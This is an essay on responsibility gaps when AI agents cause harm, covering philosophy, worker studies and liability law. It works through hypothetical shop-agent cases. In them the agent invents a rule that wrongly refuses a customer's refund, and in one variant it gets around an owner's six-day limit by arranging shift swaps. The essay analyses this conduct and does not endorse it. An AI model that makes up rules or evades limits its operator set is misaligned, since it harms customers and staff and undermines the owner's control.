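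To compare the philosophers' views, suppose the nine-day roster came about this way. Over several months, the shop's agent saved notes about the staff, including one that a certain employee always accepts extra shifts. When her colleague's child fell ill, the agent relied on this note and gave the employee every open shift. The owner had set a target for wage costs but had written no rule about rest days. On the ninth day, the employee fell off the stepladder and broke her wrist.

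### Machines that go on learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. A person has control if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it has control over the results and takes responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

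Matthias argues that machines which learn while in use break this arrangement. In one example, a vehicle on Mars photographs the ground it crosses and records how difficult each stretch is. It later uses those records to choose a route and drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle collected the data itself after landing. In another example, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in a tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but could not have predicted that particular wait. Matthias regards such errors as part of the method, not a defect in the product, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make them.

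He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a growing number of harms for which nobody is responsible. Some cases like this already existed. For example, if a technician loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society absorbs the cost. Learning machines would make such cases much more common.

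The agent's note about the willing employee resembles the vehicle's record of the terrain, since neither the owner nor the model's developer wrote it. But Matthias distinguishes systems that store their knowledge as readable symbols, which people can inspect and correct, from neural networks, whose contents people can only infer from behaviour. The language model inside the shop's agent is a neural network, but the agent's notes are ordinary text files. The owner could have opened the file, read the note and deleted it. She might not have guessed that it would lead to nine days in a row, but she had more control than the programmer of the Mars vehicle.

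### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the bombing.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, they have less control over the system's choices the more those choices depend on its own experience, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. A commanding officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that a shell will go astray, and Sparrow grants that similar reasoning may apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer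 responsible for its choice.

The machine is the last candidate, but holding it responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer in a way we would take seriously. Sparrow thinks no existing weapon comes close to this. If engineers did build such a machine, it would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put lives at risk. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to be responsible. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons.

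Sparrow's argument applies to the shop only if its agent is autonomous in his sense, meaning that the agent is the origin of its actions and they reflect its own ends. The agent needed autonomy only in the engineering sense to produce the nine-day roster. The owner supplied the wage target, and the agent pursued it in a way she didn't predict. She is therefore in much the same position as the officer who orders an artillery strike, and she accepted the risk when she put the agent to work.

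### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that blame is only one form of responsibility and that AI can weaken several forms in different ways.

| Gap | What is missing | In the case of the roster |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | This gap exists only if nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the nine days |
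| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision to those it affects | The owner can't tell the employee why she got every shift |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | It doesn't arise in a private shop, but could if a city used the agent to schedule bus drivers |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who are able and willing to do it | The owner assumed that the software took care of rest days |

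These gaps have different causes. A doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis because the software that produced it is opaque even to its designers. A public agency may be unable to explain a decision because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that reducing a product's harmful effects is somebody else's job. These gaps can arise without machine learning. Large organisations had already produced what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute a little to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

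The gaps also affect one another. The owner's failure to think about rest days is a gap in active responsibility, but it is also a good reason to blame her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point about a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. The manager is culpable for that decision, even if the crash was unpredictable. To be at fault, a person only has to foresee that the machine is dangerous to use, which is much easier than foreseeing a particular crash.

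They call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists for treating the gap as new and impossible to close, but they are just as wary of quick fixes. Software that explained its rosters better would help the owner answer the employee's questions, but an explanation on the tenth day would come too late to prevent harm. A scheme that pays for the broken wrist regardless of fault would not settle who was responsible or how to avoid the next accident. They propose meaningful human control, which means fitting the whole system, including the people in it, to human reasons and abilities.

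### Is there a gap worth worrying about?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks pessimists about responsibility gaps to specify when one occurs. He counts a case as a gap only if an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could neither control nor predict what it did, but she is plainly to blame because she was careless. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs complains that nobody has described those cases clearly.

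By this test, there is no responsibility gap in the shop case. The owner could have foreseen that a tight wage target would push shifts onto whoever never refuses them, and a one-line rule about rest days would have prevented the accident. Suppose instead that she had banned runs of more than six days, tested the agent for two months and read every roster before it took effect. The agent kept to six scheduled days but filled the other three by arranging voluntary swaps between employees, which it did not count towards the limit. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame in that case, and there would be a gap.

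Königs thinks gaps like this one do little harm. Careless people can still be blamed, so everyone still has a reason to be careful. He also separates blame from the moral duty to pay for damage, and doubts that it is always wrong to make a blameless person pay. The careful owner might owe the employee her medical costs and lost wages without having done anything wrong.

Simpson and Müller compare AI accidents to the collapse of a properly built bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comparison works only if people know what counts as being careful with AI. Engineers know what a careful bridge builder does, but nobody has established whether a shop owner should test an AI agent that schedules staff for two weeks or two years, or whether she has to read its notes. If technical experts alone set the standard, it may reflect their own interests more than the public's. Until there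 is a standard, a careless owner can sincerely believe that she was careful, and an employee will have trouble proving otherwise.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne objects that Königs contradicts himself, because a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about the definition of "gap", since Königs had already said that if the definition includes being a problem, he would deny that gaps exist.

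Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, places him among the philosophers who consider responsibility richer and more dynamic than the argument for a gap assumes. On this kind of view, responsibility doesn't depend entirely on who had control at one moment. The owner can take responsibility partly by explaining the roster to the employee, apologising, adding a rule and checking that the agent follows it. This fits how people deal with most mistakes. The view is less helpful if the owner refuses to do any of this, because the employee then needs to know what she can demand and from whom.

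Kiener (2025) sees the challenge as an abundance of responsibility, with many agents responsible for the same harm. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also reject the idea of responsibility gaps. They argue that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as the machine's designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the main question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In the roster example, some of the blame might go to a company that sold the agent without a default limit on working days. But even with several parties responsible, an employee can still end up with nothing if each sends her to the next.

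Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because a machine can relieve people of the burden of making tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. Suppose one of the two employees has to work on Christmas Eve, and both have young children. Whichever one the owner picks will have a fair complaint, and all three might prefer to leave the choice to the agent.

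The owner could have hired a temp or closed early, so the nine-day roster was not a tragic choice. Distance from a decision makes a tragic choice easier to bear, but it also makes a selfish one easier to make, as Köbis and colleagues found when people set a profit goal and let a program do the cheating. A responsibility gap therefore seems welcome only when a fair person could have defended either option, and in that case drawing lots would work as well as using an agent.

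### A theorem about unassigned responsibility

Philosophers have mostly argued about gaps from cases. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, attempt a mathematical proof. They claim that once the agents in a group are autonomous enough, no legitimate way of dividing up responsibility exists. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms for every type of outcome:

- Attributability: a party gets a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
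- Foreseeability Bound: a party's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that party did and knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem relies on two measures of autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent's action falls outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. It is 0 if human input fully determines the agent's beliefs and 1 if the supervisor's beliefs reveal nothing about them. Multiplying the two gives compound autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga interpret as the portion of the agent's behaviour that is both self-directed and based on beliefs the supervisor can't see. They also measure how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's, but this doesn't affect the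 threshold, so the theorem can give the same result for an agent that shares the supervisor's goals and one that opposes them.

The theorem applies only to groups that contain a loop in which people and agents influence one another. In the shop, the owner sets staffing levels, the agent writes a roster, the owner reacts to it and the agent adapts. If the smallest such loop has n members, the threshold for compound autonomy is 1 − 1/n. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

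The proof has four steps:

1. Take an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect. By Attributability, only they can have a share of the responsibility for it.
2. No member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 minus the compound autonomy. (If the loop contains several agents, the lowest compound autonomy among them sets the limit.)
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed that limit either. All n members together can therefore carry at most n × (1 − compound autonomy).
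4. Completeness requires a total of 1. If compound autonomy is above 1 − 1/n, the members can carry less than 1 between them, and some of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.

With one owner and one agent, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent's executive autonomy is 0.9 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.8, its compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so each party can carry at most 0.28 of the responsibility. Together they can carry at most 0.56, which leaves at least 0.44 unassigned. If the owner restricts the agent's executive autonomy to 0.6 and its epistemic autonomy to 0.7, compound autonomy falls to 0.42. Each party can then carry up to 0.58, and because 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 is more than 1, all the responsibility can be assigned.

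But the owner can carry no more than 0.58 of the responsibility, so the agent must carry at least 0.42. The axioms allow this because they treat people and machines alike. In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) ties responsibility to capacities such as reasoning, making decisions and acting intentionally, and assumes that a machine with all of them would also be conscious. We don't hold even dolphins or chimpanzees responsible, and the shop's agent could not pay the employee. If only people can carry responsibility, the owner's share falls short of 1 as soon as the agent has any compound autonomy. When that autonomy is below 0.5, the agent can nominally carry the rest, but above 0.5 even adding the agent's share isn't enough.

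The same problem affects the paper's hospital example. A physician, a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender form a loop with a compound autonomy of 0.175, below the threshold of 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga therefore conclude that legitimate frameworks exist for this system. But the physician can carry at most 0.825 of the responsibility for the outcome, so the software would have to carry at least 0.175.

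To exceed 0.5, an agent also needs an executive autonomy above 0.5, because multiplying executive autonomy by a fraction can only lower it. More than half of the agent's actions must then be ones its supervisor would not approve. An owner who keeps such an agent in charge of the roster is careless by almost any standard, and by Königs's test there would be no responsibility gap.

### Does the proof work?

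Step 2 contains a mistake. In the main text, Tibebu and Shemtaga use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to argue that what a member knows can remove only part of the uncertainty about the outcome. This doesn't imply their conclusion that the member can't assign the outcome a high probability.

Suppose that under the wage target, the agent schedules somebody for more than six consecutive days in 95 weeks out of 100. The exceptions depend on notes that the owner has never read. Nothing she knows helps her identify which weeks will be different, so the mutual information is zero. Every Sunday, she can still predict an overlong run with 95% probability, and she will be right in 95 weeks out of 100. The theorem, however, caps her foresight at 0.28 when compound autonomy is 0.72.

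The paper's appendix doesn't fix this. For one supervisor and one agent, it starts with a limit equal to the outcome's ordinary frequency plus a term that depends on information. With a frequency of 0.95, that limit would hardly restrict the owner's foresight. But the final result omits the frequency, and nothing in the derivation justifies dropping it.

The appendix's full proof for loops instead assumes that the owner can predict the 10% of actions that follow her wishes and a fifth of the remaining 90%, which gives 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28. This counts every action based on hidden beliefs as one she would predict wrongly, but in the shop she would get most of them right just by expecting the usual result.

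Matthias anticipated an appeal to statistics and argued that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle responsibility. He is right that nobody could have predicted the case of the executive on the 34th floor from that figure. But we don't normally require a guarantee before we hold people responsible for a risk. An owner who expects an overlong run in 95 weeks out of 100 can't claim to be surprised by one. Even if she expected one in only 3 weeks out of 100, she would know enough to add a rule about rest days.

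The limit on the agent's own foresight is also unsupported in a loop of two. According to the appendix, every member has to predict the hidden behaviour of some other autonomous agent, but the only other member in the shop is the owner, whose autonomy the theorem doesn't measure. If the agent could foresee the outcome perfectly, the two parties could carry 0.28 + 1 = 1.28, and the missing 0.44 would disappear. The agent would then have to carry at least 0.72, which is no better for the employee.

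Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions to the theorem. The program calculated the unassigned share with the formula from the proof, so the results were guaranteed to agree with the theorem. They acknowledge that the simulations check only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

### What the axioms imply

Even if someone repaired step 2, the axioms would give strange results in cases that involve no AI. Suppose the owner writes the nine-day roster by hand, knowing there is a one in ten chance that exhaustion will cause an accident. Suppose also that nobody else's actions make a difference. The Foreseeability Bound limits her responsibility to 0.1, while Completeness requires 1, so nine tenths of the responsibility would be missing from an ordinary case of carelessness.

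Under the axiom, foreseeability limits the size of each share of responsibility. In everyday moral judgment, it is more like a condition for being responsible at all. Someone who could reasonably foresee a serious risk can be fully responsible for the result, even if the result was unlikely. The law sometimes requires less than foreseeability. Strict liability makes a party pay regardless of fault, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, so both conflict with the axiom.

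The claim that a legitimate allocation always exists below the threshold has a related weakness. To guarantee one, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. They base this on a legal test of causation, which asks whether an act was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, but that test implies nothing about the sum of the probabilities. If the owner and the agent could each foresee the accident with a probability of 0.1, they could carry at most 0.2 of the responsibility between them, however little autonomy the agent had.

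The effect of adding people to the loop is also hard to believe.

| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold | Most that they can carry at a compound autonomy of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.12, enough for a full allocation |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.80, enough for a full allocation |

Under the theorem, an owner with 0.44 of unassigned responsibility could solve the problem by adding an assistant and a supervisor. The agent would send its rosters to the assistant, who would report to the supervisor, who would report to the owner, who would instruct the agent. The smallest loop would then have four members, enough to assign all the responsibility. In real organisations, extra links usually make it harder to work out who is responsible. The theorem gives the opposite result because it limits each member's share separately and then adds up the limits, so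 every new member increases the total that can be assigned. Llorca Albareda argues that the AI gap comes down to either many hands or collective agency. If so, the theorem does not capture the problem, because adding people should not be enough to solve it.

Removing the loop has a similar effect. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that a group without a loop is governable at any level of autonomy. If the shop's owner stopped reacting to the rosters, there would be no loop and, by the theorem, no unassigned responsibility. Their practical advice is only to keep agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. But the owner controls the agent partly through her corrections, so it would be perverse to treat their absence as an improvement.

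It is also doubtful that shares of responsibility should add up to exactly 1. Two people who plan a burglary together can each be fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of Completeness, but under that rule each defendant can owe the victim the whole amount. They accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have contributed, a standard they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. They also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. People already do something like this when they hold a business responsible for a mistake regardless of which employee made it.

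### What remains of the gap

A weaker claim holds even without the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a trilemma, three things that can't always go together: highly autonomous agents, individual responsibility based on what each person caused and foresaw, and a full allocation of responsibility. The careful owner's case shows this without any mathematics. She let the agent arrange shifts by itself, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the swaps, so nobody meets the conditions for blame.

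They are also right that audits after the event can't provide foresight. If a log explains the roster only on Monday, the owner can't use it to spot a problem on Sunday. A preview showing how many days each person will work, including swaps, would let her see the problem in time. In the paper's terms, a preview lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy because it reveals more of what the agent is acting on.

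If people want someone to answer for every outcome, they have to stop requiring personal foresight for some purposes. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Kiener (2022) asks whether people can bridge a responsibility gap at will. The shop's owner could promise her staff in writing that she will explain every roster and pay for any injury it causes. The employee would then have someone to go to. If the owner had been careful, the promise would not make her guilty of the accident, because a person can owe an explanation and payment without having been careless. Blame can therefore disappear in a few cases, but the duties to explain and compensate can still go to whoever accepts them or is assigned them by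 law.

Whether it is fair to give someone those duties depends on how much control they have. Sparrow had the same worry about the officer. The owner chose the agent, profits from it and can switch it off, so it is reasonable to expect the promise from her. It would be unfair to expect it from an employee she had named as the agent's supervisor if that employee couldn't change the agent's instructions.

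## Who answers in practice when an agent causes harm?

Many employees already answer for decisions they had no power to change. Suppose a customer buys an $80 kettle from the shop and it fails on the twelfth day. The shop's policy allows refunds for thirty days, but the agent refuses one because its notes contain a rule against returning opened electrical goods. The owner never made that rule. The customer then asks the employee at the counter for her money back. The employee can see the refusal on the screen but can't reverse it.

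Who answers for the refusal depends on where the customer takes her complaint. The employee answers for it at the counter, and the business almost certainly answers for it in court. The owner's contract with the company that supplied the agent makes the owner mostly responsible.

### Taking the blame for a machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the employee's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

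One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. That was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers nonetheless blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors rather than the designers' or managers'.

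In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The driver was also partly to blame, as she may have been looking at her phone. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Uber paid a settlement to the victim's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They prosecuted only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

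Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault before the story became public. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the automated system performed as designed, and the design was a large part of the problem.

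By these criteria, the shop's employee is likely to be blamed. The agent didn't crash, the refusal is on her screen, and she is the only person the customer can see. Elish writes about how the press and public perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. But perceptions can affect legal outcomes, because people who believe they are at fault may never claim what they are legally owed.

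### Explaining the software's decisions

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed sixteen American workers who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The researchers compared who made each decision with who had to answer for it.

In healthcare, the AI was an assistant that flagged a problem on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor decided. In finance, it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff told the customers. In management, it was a kind of manager, because its rosters and recommendations became the default and anyone who departed from them had to justify doing so. The shop's agent is an arbiter when it handles refunds and a manager when it writes the roster.

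Lee and colleagues call the bank staff "explainers-of-record". One banker said of rejected applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had two clients, friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers thought some customers who had gone bankrupt after medical events or natural disasters deserved an exception, but the system gave the managers little opportunity to record the circumstances.

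The bankers wanted explanations they could pass on, such as which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. In the kettle case, the employee would need to know which rule the agent had applied, where it came from, and how to report that it was wrong.

Workers under an AI manager had a different complaint. A crew member at a large chain wondered why one colleague was always assigned to the bar, and had no way to find out. Unfair treatment is hard to spot in a single roster, so an employee who suspects she gets every Saturday night would need to see several months of assignments. She might also miss having a manager to ask. The crew member at the chain had much less contact with managers and colleagues after the system arrived.

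Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers still have to answer for outcomes that the AI now has the authority to decide. DeBardeleben uses a similar term, "accountability asymmetry", to mean that the consequences fall outside the software. Lee and colleagues add that they often fall on whoever is nearest.

The study can't establish how common this is. Each role came almost entirely from one sector, so some of the differences may be due to differences between hospitals and banks rather than between kinds of AI. The researchers interviewed no customers, system designers or executives who had bought the systems. Most of the software was simpler than an agent that plans and acts over many steps.

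In a longer field study, *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) found that the explanations themselves can get worse. A large German bank handed its loan decisions to a predictive AI tool in 2017. Consultants entered each customer's details into the tool. They couldn't overrule the result but had to explain it, using a one-page list of reasons that often made no sense to them. One consultant was baffled that the tool could refuse somebody with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation".

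Many consultants hid the list and invented ordinary-sounding banking reasons, such as inflation, a new income threshold or a poor credit history. When one customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. Customers rarely argued, because they assumed the consultant knew best, but some went to another bank. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), the researchers' account for managers, adds that several customers noticed the consultants' uncertainty.

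The German consultants knew they were guessing and did it to protect their standing as experts, while an owner may repeat an agent's false report in good faith. The result for the customer is much the same. If the shop's employee tells her the manufacturer has changed its terms, she will go home without learning that the shop owes her $80.

Things went differently at the other two workplaces Mayer and colleagues studied. At a biotechnology company, the staff who selected seeds at first made vague remarks about seed colour, but as the supply chain managers they served kept asking questions, they gradually began using the AI's output in their answers. Recruiters at a consumer goods company showed managers the AI's scores and graphs from the start. The researchers attribute the differences to whether clients saw the experts' knowledge as unique and how much the two sides interacted. Three workplaces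 are too few to confirm this, but a shop counter resembles the bank, since a customer with a broken kettle may come in only once.

Managers can also shift blame onto the software. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. The researchers gave them all the same document but attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee" (Fortune, 2026). When they presented the AI as an employee, individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points and the accountability managers assigned to the AI rose by 8. These managers were also more likely to ask a colleague to review the work, which adds another person to blame if the review misses something.

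A common remedy is to name a person who is accountable for everything an agent decides. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) discusses an article that recommended this after surveying 29 AI experts for MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG. That article also recommended sharing responsibility among the developers, the deployer and the people who set the agent's scope, which is far harder to arrange than naming one person. If the shop's owner named the employee at the counter, she would also have to give that employee the power to pay the refund and correct the agent's notes.

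### What the owner agreed to

An agent's owner may have agreed to pay for its mistakes herself. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* examined fourteen documents for nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026, and found that terms of service treat an agent's conduct as the user's own. Some of the documents also limit the provider's liability. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. An owner who had paid $100 or less could therefore recover no more than $100, even if she proved that the provider was at fault.

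The terms for Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses from certain claims. For JetBrains, these include claims about what users put into its AI and what they get out. OpenAI offers its enterprise customers some protection against claims over the model's output, but not for beta products or if the customer disabled or ignored its safety features.

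This arrangement makes sense for a tool that suggests code to a programmer who reads every line. It fits less well when an agent carries out dozens of steps before anyone reviews them, because the terms are written for users who can check the results. The drafters know that the products are changing, and Anthropic's terms already cover "Actions", which include operating software and interacting with other systems. But developers may see such terms only once, when they create an account.

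Companies that sell customer-service agents may offer better terms than these, and a large retailer has more power to negotiate than a kitchenware shop with two employees. Whatever the terms, the customer never agreed to them, so they can't reduce what the shop owes her. They affect only how the owner and the supplier divide the cost of paying her.

### Duties that a contract can't move

Some duties can't be transferred even if both parties to a contract want to transfer them. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish the interface boundary, where people start and route the work, from the accountability boundary, where somebody reviews the result and stands behind it. Agents make the interface boundary easy to move. Whether the accountability boundary can also move depends on how much it costs to verify the output and how far responsibility for it can transfer.

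An accounting firm could have an outside agent extract figures from invoices, since mistakes are fairly easy to spot and a supplier can agree to take responsibility for them. The firm can't have an agent sign off on an audit in the same way. Lenders and investors rely on an audit because a qualified firm has signed it, and an agent's signature would be of little use to them even if its analysis were better.

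Employers face a similar limit. English law, for example, treats an employer's duty to take reasonable care for staff safety as non-delegable. An employer may pay someone else to carry out the work, but remains liable if they do it carelessly. Suppose the shop is in England and a supplier promises in writing to take full responsibility for the rosters. If a careless roster leads to the fall from the stepladder, the owner is still liable to the employee, and the supplier's promise only helps her recover the money afterwards.

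Hydari and Muzaffar also describe how a business can lose track of its own rules, a problem they call rule debt. When people instruct agents in ordinary language, rules build up outside the systems that normally store and control them. Nobody owns these rules, tests them or records when they change. The agent's note about opened electrical goods has the same faults, although the agent wrote it rather than a person. The shop is responsible for every refusal that follows from the note, even if nobody there knows it exists.

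### When a business blames its chatbot

Courts have already dealt with a case much like the kettle example. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who is liable to consumers "wide open", which is true only of some cases.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about the fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within ninety days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt the discount. It argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal found this argument remarkable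 because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part against another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims and doesn't bind other courts, but a German court took a similar view in June 2026. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and treated them as an expression of Google's own business. Google had argued that users could check the answers. The two cases involved different laws, but neither ruling let a company make the public responsible for checking its software.

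The kettle customer has an easier case than Moffatt, who had to show that the chatbot's answer was careless and that relying on it had cost money. She has a receipt and a published policy that allows refunds for thirty days. The shop owes her a refund under its own terms, whether a person, an agent or a broken web form refused it. If the agent had promised her a refund on the thirty-third day, she would need an argument more like Moffatt's.

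In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Jones Walker ask whether a developer, deployer or user could escape liability by pointing to the system's autonomy. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't make anyone liable. The person suing still has to prove her case, and the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people share the fault. A business that had taken every reasonable precaution could therefore still win a negligence case over its agent's conduct, but it would have to defend its own choices instead of blaming the agent.

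### Europe and Singapore

The EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who can't change anything would not qualify, so the article makes it harder for a deployer to make her take the blame for harm she had no power to prevent.

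These duties apply only to uses listed as high-risk. Refunds aren't on the list, so Article 14 doesn't help the customer. The list does include assessing people's creditworthiness and allocating work based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The shop's roster could therefore count as high-risk if the agent gives an employee extra shifts because its notes describe her as willing.

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for listed uses, such as credit and employment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. Medsker and Virmani describe the delay as part of a regulatory retreat just as companies are putting more agents to work.

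They also point to the loss of the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have helped people get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. That would have been useful to anyone suing over a decision whose workings only the company could inspect.

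The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers some of the same issues. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even if they weren't careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so the customer can't use it to recover $80. The employee who broke her wrist might have a claim against the developer of the scheduling software, but she would have to answer the argument that the software worked properly and the owner had set it up badly.

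Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, starts from the position that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, divide responsibility clearly among the people involved, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It gives customers no new right to compensation.

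### The developer's share

The rules are weakest for the company that built the model. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The kettle case shows how a gap can arise. The customer has a contract with the shop but none with the developer. If she sues the developer for negligence, it can argue that it could not have foreseen this refusal. Europe's product liability rules exclude her kind of loss. If the owner pays her and then tries to recover the money, the terms of service may prevent it.

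In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that the difficult cases are harms that the user didn't fully choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee. Yao proposes that courts look at how the person and the agent were working together. If the agent was only a tool, ordinary law on product defects and warnings would apply. Cases where the two had planned together, or where the agent had drifted on its own, would need separate treatment. The rule about opened goods looks like drift, because the owner neither wrote it nor discussed it with the agent.

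If a customer can get $80 back from the shop that deployed the agent, it makes little difference to them whether the developer pays. The developer's liability matters much more when the harm exceeds what the deployer can afford. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for legal changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

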